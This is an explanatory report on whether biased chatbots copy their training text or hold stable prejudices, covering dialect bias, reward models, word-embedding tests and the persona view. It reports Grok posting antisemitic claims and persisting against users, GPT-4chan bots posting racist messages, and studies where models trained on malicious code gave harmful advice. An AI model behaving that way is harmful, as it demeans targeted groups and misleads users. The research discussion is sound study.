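# Do Biased Chatbots Mimic Their Training Data or Hold Stable Prejudices?

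## What the question is and how a chatbot learns to speak

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Chatbots sometimes produce racist or otherwise prejudiced language, and they sometimes treat people differently by race, gender or dialect without using rude words. Researchers disagree about what such output reveals about the system that produces it.

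Two cases show why the question is hard to settle by reading a chatbot's output alone. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, days after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which three normally polite models rated pairs of tweets with the same intent. On average, the models rated the version in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, lower for intelligence and politeness.

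Grok's posts are plainly vile, but they may reflect the new instructions more than any lasting hostility in the model. The tweet ratings contain nothing vile, and nobody told the model to produce the gap between them. If an employer used such a model to sort applicants, a similar gap could go unnoticed for years.

### From predicting words to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that, given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates how likely each possible token would be to come next if the sequence came from the same source as its training text. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Because each draw involves chance, the same question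 can get different replies. One offensive sentence therefore proves that the sentence had some probability under that prompt, but not how much.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers assemble a training corpus, the body of text from which the model first learns, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, written θ) to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₙ log P_θ(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ)

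Here N is the number of predictions, and P_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The objective rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, and it rewards truth and fairness only to the extent that they improve those predictions.

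*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) illustrates the consequence with the word "nurse". A nurse works in healthcare, probably wears blue at work, and probably wears a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of what the word means, while wearing blue is a harmless regularity. The dress is also a regularity, but someone who assumes that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse has done something wrong. All three facts appear in text as the same kind of pattern, and the training objective cannot distinguish between them.

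Pretraining produces a base model, which can pick up bias from the text in its corpus. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked this process by measuring how strongly a model favoured the stereotyped sentence in a pair, such as one sentence that calls Italy full of lazy people and another that calls it full of diligent people. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, this preference rose most sharply during roughly the first 7 per cent of pretraining, alongside the model's general command of the language.

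The choice of training text also affects bias scores, though developers can't easily steer its effect. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from Reddit. Leaving Reddit out brought the gender scores closer to even but moved the race scores in opposite directions on two tests. Chance also plays some part. The same researchers compared ten training runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's starting values and other random details. On one test, the finished models' overall scores spanned about 4 percentage points, while their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.

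A base model continues documents, so it may respond to a question with another question. To turn it into a chatbot, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's turn. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that this format alone produces a rudimentary assistant. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the assistant's replies more helpful, more accurate and less harmful.

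In one common method of post-training, human annotators read two candidate replies and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores replies accordingly. Developers then tune the language model to produce replies that score highly. Bias can come from the annotators, who may not resemble the chatbot's users, or from the reward model's mistakes.

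*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English. A rule-based program rewrote prompts and replies from mainstream American English to add features of African American English. On the rewritten texts, the models picked the preferred reply less accurately, by 4 percentage points on average, and all 17 gave the rewritten replies lower scores. But on another set of pairs, which people had written or translated, 11 of the 17 models tended to score the African American English version higher, which weakens the evidence from the lower scores. Stilted machine rewriting may explain part of the penalty, but the two sets are hard to compare because the human-written texts also came without a prompt.

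The last influence on a chatbot's replies is the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it writes. It often begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the model's developer or the company that built the product. These instructions take precedence over the user's message, and the user normally can't see them. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested six commercial models by stating the user's social group either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. The models' descriptions of demographic groups showed more bias when the information was in the system prompt. The conversation also becomes part of the prompt as it grows, so a user can pull the replies towards a tone that no developer chose.

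### What the words mean

This report is about social bias, which *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as differential treatment or outcomes that result from historical and structural imbalances of power between social groups. "Bias" also has a neutral sense, a systematic lean away from some standard, and every learning system needs some bias of that kind.

Resnik defines harmful bias more exactly, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs with those it would assign if its representation of the input left out everything it should not use, such as race. The larger the distance between the two sets, the more the forbidden information affects the model's outputs. (Resnik's printed formula uses the inverse of this distance, which would give the most biased model the lowest score; the distance itself fits the idea.) Which information is forbidden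 is a moral question whose answer depends on the task, since a doctor may need to know a person's sex when an employer may not.

A stereotype is a generalisation about the members of a group, such as that Italians are lazy. An attitude is a stance towards something, and a prejudice is an unfavourable attitude to people because of their group. Philosophers use "attitude" more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most treat belief as a "propositional attitude", a stance towards the kind of thing that a sentence expresses. People disagree about whether a language model can have attitudes in either sense, and Shanahan and colleagues think it inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to one.

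"Disposition" is a weaker term. It means a tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations, whether or not the tendency is showing now. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it stands untouched on a shelf. Saying that a model has a disposition to rate a dialect lower predicts what the model will do with many inputs. It implies nothing about feelings or beliefs, so evidence can count for or against it.

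An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside the model that stands for a concept and that researchers can read or alter. A model can have a representation without the corresponding disposition, and vice versa. For example, it may represent a racial stereotype because it needs to predict a bigot's dialogue in a novel, but never apply that stereotype to a job applicant. It may also mark applicants down through many small associations, without any representation of the stereotype that anyone could find.

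Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues distinguish overt from covert bias in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). Overt bias appears when someone names a group and asks the model about it. Covert bias shows only indirectly, for instance when a model draws different conclusions about the writer of "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the writer of "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Kondapally and colleagues use "overt" a little more broadly, counting a test as overt if the prompt names the dialect, even if it mentions no group of people.

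### Where a bias comes from, what it is and what it does

People who ask whether a chatbot "just copies its training data" usually have several questions in mind, which may include where a bias came from, what it now consists of, and what it causes. Answering one doesn't settle the others.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied where models' cognitive biases come from. These are systematic errors of reasoning and aren't specifically about race. They trained different base models on the same sets of example instructions and answers, then compared the finished models. Models that shared a base model resembled each other much more than models that shared instruction data. That is good evidence that pretraining is the main source of those errors. It doesn't show whether a finished model has one settled tendency or many tendencies, with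 the prompt determining which one appears.

The same distinction applies to social bias. A man who learned contempt for his neighbours from his parents still has the contempt, and nobody would accept his upbringing as an excuse. Likewise, a model's bias can come from its training data and still be stable. "Mimicry" and "prejudice" are therefore partly answers to different questions, one about where the bias came from and the other about whether the model has a stable bias. The claim that does conflict with a stable bias is that the bias appears only under some prompts or in some tests.

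The effects of biased output also need their own evidence. Neumann and colleagues distinguish representational harm, in which output demeans or misdescribes a group, from allocative harm, in which people lose resources or opportunities. Grok's posts did representational harm. A lower rating for a dialect becomes allocative harm once somebody uses the ratings to choose whom to interview, even if a quirk of the rating scale caused the lower rating.

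### Four views and what turns on them

Resnik defends the corpus view, which holds that a model produces biased text because people wrote biased text and the training objective rewards matching it closely. On this view, the prejudice belongs to the writers, and the model reproduces the statistical patterns it left in their text.

The persona view treats the chatbot as a character. Shanahan and colleagues, and later Marks and colleagues, hold that a language model can simulate many characters. On this view, a chatbot produces a slur because it fits the character that training and the prompt have evoked.

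Hofmann and colleagues see a more settled prejudice that persists beneath a model's polite answers. On this view, the bias is a disposition of the model, and it affects judgments about people whose race nobody has mentioned.

The tests themselves may also be at fault. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue that personality and risk tests given to models mostly measure response bias, a habit of favouring one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question. If tests of prejudice have the same flaw, some reported prejudices are products of the questionnaire.

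Four factual questions separate these views. The first is whether a bias persists when the wording, setting or session changes. A disposition of the model should persist, a character's bias should change with the character, and a response habit should become apparent when a tester reverses the scale. The second is whether safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful replies, removes a bias or only stops its open expression. The third is how far bias in language carries over into decisions about jobs or criminal sentences. The fourth is whether the model represents a biased decision as harmful when it makes one. If it does, ignorance can't be the whole explanation, but this wouldn't refute the persona view, since a character in a story can do what its author knows to be wrong.

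The answer affects which remedy developers choose. If the bias comes from the training data, they have to change that data, and Yahia and colleagues recommend acting during pretraining, before the pattern has set. If the bias belongs to the assistant's character, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* suggests shaping that character, partly by adding better examples of AI conduct to the training data.

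If a model holds a prejudice of its own, the remedy is to retrain it against that prejudice. Kondapally and colleagues tried this by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap narrowed for half of the traits and widened for several others. If the test is at fault, the model may not need changing. Meyer and colleagues want tests rebuilt around questions on which a real trait and a response habit would lead to opposite answers. Without this step, a company could spend months retraining a model to remove a bias that came only from the questionnaire.

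## The view that biased language is reproduced from the training text

The corpus view has two well-known defences. Both attribute a model's bias to the people who wrote its training text, but they differ on what the model learns from that text.

### Stochastic parrots

The more famous defence is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely the forms are to occur together and without reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues argue that a model, unlike a person in conversation, has nothing to communicate and no idea of what the listener knows, because its training data contain only words. They argue that readers supply the meaning out of habit.

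If this view is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a chatbot dislikes anyone. Bender put the point more simply in a 2021 Tech Brew interview, *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*, saying that the system reproduces patterns from its training data.

Bender and colleagues also explain why the patterns are worse than one might expect from a very large sample of human writing. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 per cent of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men. Harassment drives some people off the large platforms, so they contribute less text. Filters can skew the text further. One large corpus excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other. Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic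 views make up a larger share of English training data than of public opinion. A model that matched its corpus perfectly could therefore be more prejudiced than the public.

### From counts to a completion

A small example with invented counts shows how a pattern in text becomes a pattern in output. Suppose a corpus describes two groups, islanders and mainlanders, only as "lazy" or "friendly".

| | "lazy" | "friendly" | Total |
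|---|---|---|---|
| Islanders | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Mainlanders | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The conditional probability of "lazy" is its share of the descriptions of each group:

P(lazy | islander) = 60 / 200 = 0.30

P(lazy | mainlander) = 90 / 900 = 0.10

In the corpus, "lazy" describes mainlanders more often than islanders, but only because mainlanders appear more often. Prediction depends on the share of each group's descriptions that use the word. A model that has learned these shares and samples its next word accordingly will write "lazy" three times in ten after "The islander was" and once in ten after "The mainlander was".

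Training also penalises a model for treating the two groups equally. Under the pretraining loss formula, a model that gives "lazy" a probability of 0.30 after "islander" has an average loss of 0.61 on those sentences. If it used the mainlanders' figure of 0.10 for both groups, its loss on the islander sentences would rise to 0.76, so the adjustments that reduce the loss also teach the model the stereotype.

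Real models compute each probability from everything in the prompt instead of keeping a table of counts, so "The islander, who had been up since dawn mending nets, was" would give a different result.

### Resnik's argument

Resnik defends a stronger conclusion, that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. The argument has five premises:

1. A language model is a probability distribution over strings of words, and a good one closely approximates the distribution of human text.
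2. Hidden processes in people's heads produce that text. They include grammar and a rough grasp of physics, and they also include racial and gender stereotypes.
3. A model that approximates human text as well as current models do has captured important parts of those hidden processes.
4. Nothing in the training objective separates the meaning of a word from a harmless regularity or a harmful one.
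5. Later training can't reliably supply the missing distinction.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, at least for base models. The third is plausible, and Resnik says it would be "shocking" if it were false, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. The corpus contains writing by bigots and by their critics, so a model that approximated it perfectly would continue a white supremacist's forum post differently from a civil rights pamphlet. Such a model could produce prejudice when prompted with prejudiced text, but it would apply a stereotype to a neutral question only if the stereotype were also common in neutral text. Stereotypes often are common there. Resnik points out that "nurse" appears far more often in sentences with "she" or "her".

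The fourth premise looks weakest. The training text is full of people drawing moral distinctions, such as women doctors complaining that patients took them for nurses, or novels where the bigot turns out to be wrong. Predicting such text well requires some information about which assumptions people resent. Resnik admits having no proof that models fail to encode the distinction, and asks those who think models do encode it for evidence beyond a model's own answers.

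One of Resnik's own examples may be evidence that text gives a model some basis for telling harmful things from harmless ones. Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious computer code, and the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, in one case suggesting a hitman to someone tired of their husband. Resnik takes this to show how little anyone understands the connections inside a model. But training on malicious code could hardly have affected advice about marriage unless the model already represented something common to both, probably harmfulness. This doesn't show that the model sorts stereotypes correctly.

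For the fifth premise, Resnik looks at how developers train on human feedback. In the usual method, they adjust the model to maximise

average reward − β · D(P_new ‖ P_old)

where D measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model can drift into gibberish that happens to fool the reward model. With it, whatever the pretrained model found likely keeps some pull on the finished one, including its biases. Resnik adds that a few annotators with vague instructions decide what counts as harmful, and that norms can change faster than companies release models. All this makes a clean removal hard to guarantee. It doesn't make one impossible, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty on a narrow set of replies.

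Resnik also limits the conclusion to models trained on one huge and mostly unselected sample of text, with no evidence from sources other than text, and accepts that it might not hold if those conditions changed. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word, though the argument gives reason to expect bias when developers train on whatever people happened to write.

Resnik and Bender's group differ over what the model learns. Resnik rejects the belief that these systems merely mimic their training data, and credits their power to generalisation. For example, writers rarely mention *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae together, but both often appear near the word "outnumbered". A model can use that shared word to connect them, which makes "parrot" a poor name for it. It could likewise connect a group with a crime through a chain of intermediate words, even if no writer ever put the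 two in one sentence.

### An association test for word vectors

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) had already tested whether ordinary text is enough to produce human-like associations. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers). Words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Their main set of embeddings had 300 numbers per word, computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. They measured the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

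Their model was the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can and tend to be quicker when the paired categories seem to belong together. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces speed with similarity. It takes two equal sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, it computes

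s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and then the effect size

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here is the calculation for four words with invented similarities.

| Word | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| daisy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
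| wasp | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| flea | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.148, so d = 0.25 / 0.148 = 1.69. The largest possible value of d is 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) note in an earlier version of the paper.

To check whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers regroup the target words into two new equal sets and count how often the difference between them is larger than the difference between the original sets. Four words allow only six regroupings, which is far too few for this check, but the actual flower test used 25 flowers and 25 insects.

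The flower test gave an effect size of 1.50. White American names were closer to pleasant words than Black American names were, with an effect size of 1.41, and men's names were closer to career words than women's names were, at 1.81. Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tried. In a related test on 50 occupations, the strength of the link between an occupation's vector and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of that occupation in the United States. The same vectors reflected both prejudice and accurate labour statistics, much as Resnik's nurse example would suggest.

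The scores describe words averaged over a huge number of writers, so they aren't comparable with human scores and don't show what a chatbot will say. The title of the 2016 version says that text "necessarily" yields human biases. The 2017 title rightly drops that word, because the experiments show that ordinary web text was enough to produce the associations, but not whether better text would avoid them.

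### Whether model output follows the text

Early results with text generators fitted the view well. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 openings such as "Two Muslims walked into a" and got violent continuations. GPT-3 also linked Muslims with violence when it completed analogies and wrote stories, and this bias was severe even compared with its biases about other religions. Abid and colleagues wrote that the bias appeared "consistently and creatively", which suggests that GPT-3 was composing new violent scenes rather than just repeating old ones.

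Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found few violent completions in InstructGPT, a later model that OpenAI had tuned to avoid toxic output. When their prompts used common names associated with each religion, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold and the bias against Muslims became clear. Resnik's account of chained associations would predict this, because a name is an indirect cue to religion.

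It is harder to show that a bias comes from the text rather than from the world it describes. Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, found that GPT-2 placed a larger share of women in their five most common jobs than the American labour market does. They compared the model's output with labour statistics, not with its training text, so the exaggeration could have come from either that text or the model.

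Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, avoided part of this problem by choosing a stereotype that official statistics contradict. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce don't differ systematically in age. But women appear younger online, and female celebrities on the film site IMDb, for instance, were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. The researchers measured how strongly GPT-2 Large associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", with gender and with age. The more strongly the model associated a category with men, the more it associated that category with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

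Guilbeault and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, for 34,560 résumés covering 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupation and had almost a year less experience. This age gap matches how the internet depicts men and women but not the census data, which is good evidence that the model learned it from those depictions. The researchers didn't search ChatGPT's own training data, though, so they could only infer that the bias came from there.

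### The Gutman and Gilead study

*From Myth to Model* (Gutman and Gilead, 2026), a study of Jewish stereotypes, shows that such inferences can be persuasive but incomplete. Gutman and Gilead had GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, generate 126 Jewish names, such as Ethan Katz, and 126 non-Jewish names, such as Tyler Johnson, for Americans aged 18 to 80. The model then wrote a biography of about 100 words for each name, including the person's home, job, good and bad traits, and values.

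The researchers removed the names and all references to religion from the biographies, then asked the model to rate the people described. Characters originally given Jewish names scored higher for competence, privilege, dominance, self-control and obsessiveness, and lower for likeability and concern for the group. The pattern held on two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral. The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says* reports that 378 people also rated the biographies, and Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports that human readers found the same patterns. Their ratings show that the stereotype was in the biographies themselves and wasn't just added by the model when it rated them.

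Gutman and Gilead next asked which fictional characters matched each profile. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) lists Michael Corleone, Hannibal Lecter and Sherlock Holmes among the matches for the Jewish profile, and Charlie Brown, Bilbo Baggins and Marge Simpson for the other. Finally, the researchers told three models that they were studying prejudice and asked which social groups people link with the first set of traits, and all three models named Jews.

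That last step is weak evidence, since a model told that the subject is prejudice has been given a strong hint. The first step has a similar problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports that the researchers prompted the model to imagine itself as a novelist skilled at choosing names to suit characters' traits. This encourages the model to use literary convention, which needn't carry over to its judgments of real people. The study shows that the model produces the portrait without any hostile request. It doesn't show where in the corpus the portrait came from, because the researchers didn't investigate that.

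The two researchers describe their finding differently, and their data are compatible with both descriptions. Tel Aviv University quotes Gutman as saying that such systems may reproduce stereotypes embedded in their training data. Gilead says that models "may be predisposed to evaluate Jewish individuals" according to old antisemitic tropes, which is closer to a claim that the models have a disposition.

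### Copying, generalising and how to trace them

A model can produce a biased sentence by repeating a passage it memorised from the training text, or by drawing on a regularity it learned from thousands of passages to produce a sentence that nobody wrote before. Bender and colleagues report that researchers have extracted personal information word for word from a model, and that larger models are more prone to this. Most of the bias in these studies looks like the second kind. The biographies in the Gutman and Gilead study, for example, were new texts about invented people.

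If a model's training data is public, researchers can directly check whether its replies copy that data. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the least common ones, and shows the user the documents that contain them. An index of all the training data lets it do this in seconds.

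Finding a chatbot's biased wording in its training data proves that the words were there to copy, though a common phrase will match thousands of documents that had nothing to do with the reply. Finding no match proves even less, because a search would miss an old slander put in new words. Many commercial chatbots can't be checked this way because the companies don't publish their training data.

Influence estimates can reach beyond exact wording. They ask how the probability of a given reply would change if one training document counted slightly more. For a document z, the estimate is

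influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the log probability of the reply, L is the model's loss on the document, and each ∇ lists how a quantity changes as each parameter changes. H describes how the total training loss curves around the current parameters. Roughly, a document has a large positive influence if learning from it changes the parameters in a way that also makes the reply more likely, even if the document and the reply share no phrases. H is far too large to compute exactly for a big model, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes a tiny change to a fully trained model. If a stereotype comes from a million documents, each one's influence may also be too small to measure.

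The most convincing way to test whether a bias comes from the training text is to change the text, train a new model on it and compare the two models. To test a stereotype about islanders, for example, a researcher could swap "islander" and "mainlander" throughout the text. If the stereotype comes from those sentences, the new model should apply it to mainlanders instead. Each version requires a full training run, so researchers mostly do this with small models.

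### Experiments that alter the training text

The mixed results of Yahia and colleagues' Reddit comparison showed that removing a notorious source doesn't reliably reduce bias. Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added toxic text, training versions of OLMo-1B on ordinary web text with varying amounts of material from 4chan, a forum known for abuse.

The base models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic text, as the corpus view predicts, but their toxicity was also easier to remove. As the share of toxic data grew, the models' internal representation of toxicity became more distinct from their other representations. When the researchers suppressed this representation, these models had a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than models trained on clean text.

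In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included invented documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The models chose harmful actions more often when the text included more examples of bad behaviour. Adding examples of good behaviour cut the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and part of the effect remained after post-training.

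The experiment measured misconduct by an AI, not racial or gender bias, so its figures don't apply to those biases. It does give firm evidence, firmer than a correlation would provide, that pretraining text can cause later conduct. It also complicates the view that models simply reproduce their training text, because the models applied descriptions of AI systems to their own behaviour, which is different from repeating them.

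### When the output and the text disagree

Bender and colleagues expect models to both reproduce and amplify the biases in their data. In Social Science Space's *Mahzarin Banaji on Social Cognition* (2026), Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist who helped create the Implicit Association Test, also says that AI both mimics and amplifies human bias. Amplification at first seems to count against the corpus view, because a model that only copied its training text shouldn't be more biased than that text.

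Some amplification comes only from how a program picks words. Suppose a corpus uses "she" for nurses 80 per cent of the time. A program that always picks the most likely word will write "she" every time, even if the model has learned the correct proportion. Many products do this more mildly with a setting called temperature, which favours likely words when it is low. At a temperature of 0.5, the islanders' chance of "lazy" falls from 30 to about 16 per cent and the mainlanders' from 10 to about 1. Whether an auditor finds less bias or more depends on the measure, because the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14 while the ratio grows from 3 to nearly 13.

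*Bias of AI-generated content* (2024) compares articles written by models with the original articles from The New York Times and Reuters. The male or female share of gendered words differed from the original's by an average of 32 percentage points in GPT-2's articles and 15 in ChatGPT's. These figures ignore direction, so an excess of female words counts the same as an excess of male words. Two reporters covering the same event would also differ somewhat. The models learned from far more than newspapers, so the gap doesn't show that they departed from their training text.

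This view is harder to reconcile with biases that run opposite to those in the training text. Hofmann and colleagues found that chatbots, when asked directly, described African Americans in more flattering terms than the average web text does. In some hiring tests, chatbots favour the group that the usual stereotype would disadvantage. Bias can also vary between related models. InstructGPT showed only a weak bias against Muslims when prompts named the religion, but Hemmatian and colleagues found one many times stronger in ChatGPT, whatever the wording of the prompt. They suspect that continued development had undone some of the earlier correction. Pretraining frequencies alone can't easily explain such differences.

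A defender can correctly answer that post-training also uses data, and that models learn annotators' preferences from it. But this makes the view almost impossible to refute, because everything a model does comes from some training signal. The version worth testing is that a model's bias follows the frequencies in its pretraining text. This explains base models well, along with stereotypes that nobody has tried to train away, but it is at best an incomplete explanation of bias in finished chatbots.

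### What the view predicts

If the testable version is right, models from rival companies should share most of their biases, because they are trained on much of the same web text. A model trained on older text should have older prejudices. Bender and colleagues warn of this as "value-lock", in which a model preserves attitudes that society has since given up. Biases should also differ between languages whose writers hold different attitudes, and rebalancing the training text about a group should change how a model describes that group.

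The view also predicts that a model's bias will vary with context, because bias varies across the training text. A prompt that resembles an extremist forum should get a different continuation from one that resembles a medical journal, and a stereotype should be strongest in the contexts where writers use it most. If a bias were equally strong in every context, including those where the training text shows none, it would need another explanation.

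A researcher could test this view more precisely by inventing a people who appear nowhere in the training text, giving them a name that resembles no real one, and asking a model to judge them. The model might still judge them harshly if the training text is generally hostile to strangers. But if this view is correct, the model should have no specific stereotype about them, and adding a few invented documents to its training should be enough to give it one.

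## The view that the bias belongs to a character the model plays

The persona view and the corpus view both predict that bias will vary with context. On the persona view, it varies with the kind of speaker from the training text that the model is simulating. Novels, interviews and forum arguments all have speakers, and a model must track who is talking to predict such text well. A slur the model produces while simulating one speaker is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it simulates another.

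### Simulators and their characters

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite values without favoring either side. janus calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, and argues that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals. A good enough predictor should therefore be able to write a convincing racist character, as a good novelist can.

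Shanahan and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots. They compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who studies one part in advance. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot "thinks of" an object. If the player gives up, sees the answer and asks the program to regenerate it, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier replies, because it never chose one. In the same way, they argue, a chatbot keeps a range of possible characters open, and each exchange narrows the range.

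"Role play with large language models" concludes that a base model has no "true authentic voice". On this view, users who trick a chatbot into being abusive don't expose a hidden self. They show that the model can play a nasty character, which is unsurprising given its training text. However, the argument is about base models, and companies work hard to give the finished product a voice of its own.

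### How a prompt selects a speaker

The selection resembles ordinary inference from clues. If c stands for a kind of speaker, the probability of a reply is

P(reply | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) · P(reply | c, prompt)

and Bayes' rule gives the weight on each speaker:

P(c | prompt) ∝ P(c) · P(prompt | c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of speakers are courteous and 1 per cent are trolls. A troll's next sentence contains a slur 30 per cent of the time, and a courteous person's does 0.01 per cent of the time. Without further clues, the chance of a slur in the next sentence is about 0.3 per cent. If the conversation already contains a sneering joke that a troll is a hundred times more likely to make than a courteous person, the probability that the speaker is a troll rises to about 50 per cent. The chance of a slur then rises to about 15 per cent, although neither kind of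 speaker has become more likely to use one.

Nobody has shown that models compute this sum, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters. But the formula explains why a small change in tone could have a large effect on what follows.

Marks and colleagues extend the account to training. In their persona selection model, a language model learns to play many characters during pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect each training example to move the Assistant towards the sort of character that would give the example's reply to its request. They cite a model that, after researchers trained it to use archaic names for birds, also stated that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s.

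The same reasoning explains why the framing of a training example matters. When Betley and colleagues trained models on malicious code, the models gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. This effect disappears if the user's request in each example explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. By this logic, a developer could train a model on a film villain's racist lines without making the Assistant racist, if the request made clear whose lines they were.

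### Tay, GPT-4chan and Grok

Three notorious chatbots show that the source of racist text affects what the text is evidence of. Users supplied it to Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls that they baited Tay into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, in less than 24 hours, and that Microsoft then took it down. Some users told Tay to repeat what they wrote, so those posts are evidence of neither a prejudice nor a character. Tay also predated today's large language models.

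GPT-4chan produced racist text because of its training. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, took an open base model called GPT-J and trained it further on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board. He then ran bots powered by the model on the same board, where they posted thousands of messages without anyone having to bait them into racism. The training had changed the model's parameters so that it wrote like the board's regulars by default. A model that produces racist posts in thread after thread has a racist disposition in the sense defined earlier, though one can also describe the result as a character.

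Grok's outburst in July 2025, during which it called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game villain, apparently involved no retraining. It came after the new instruction about politically incorrect claims that Czopek describes. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model, not the model itself. It said that for about 16 hours, Grok had outdated instructions not to fear causing offence and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it echoed nearby extremist posts. xAI's account is close to a persona explanation, in which the instructions and the thread together determine which character the model plays.

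The Decoder traces the episode to a less accidental cause, Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. It adds that without such guidelines Grok would often contradict him. If so, the guidelines pulled Grok away from its usual character.

The echo explanation does not easily account for one widely shared thread. According to CBS News, Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" and commented on her surname, "Every damn time". When users asked what that meant, Grok said that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. The historian Angus Johnston said that nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted before Grok did, and that Grok continued even as several users argued against it.

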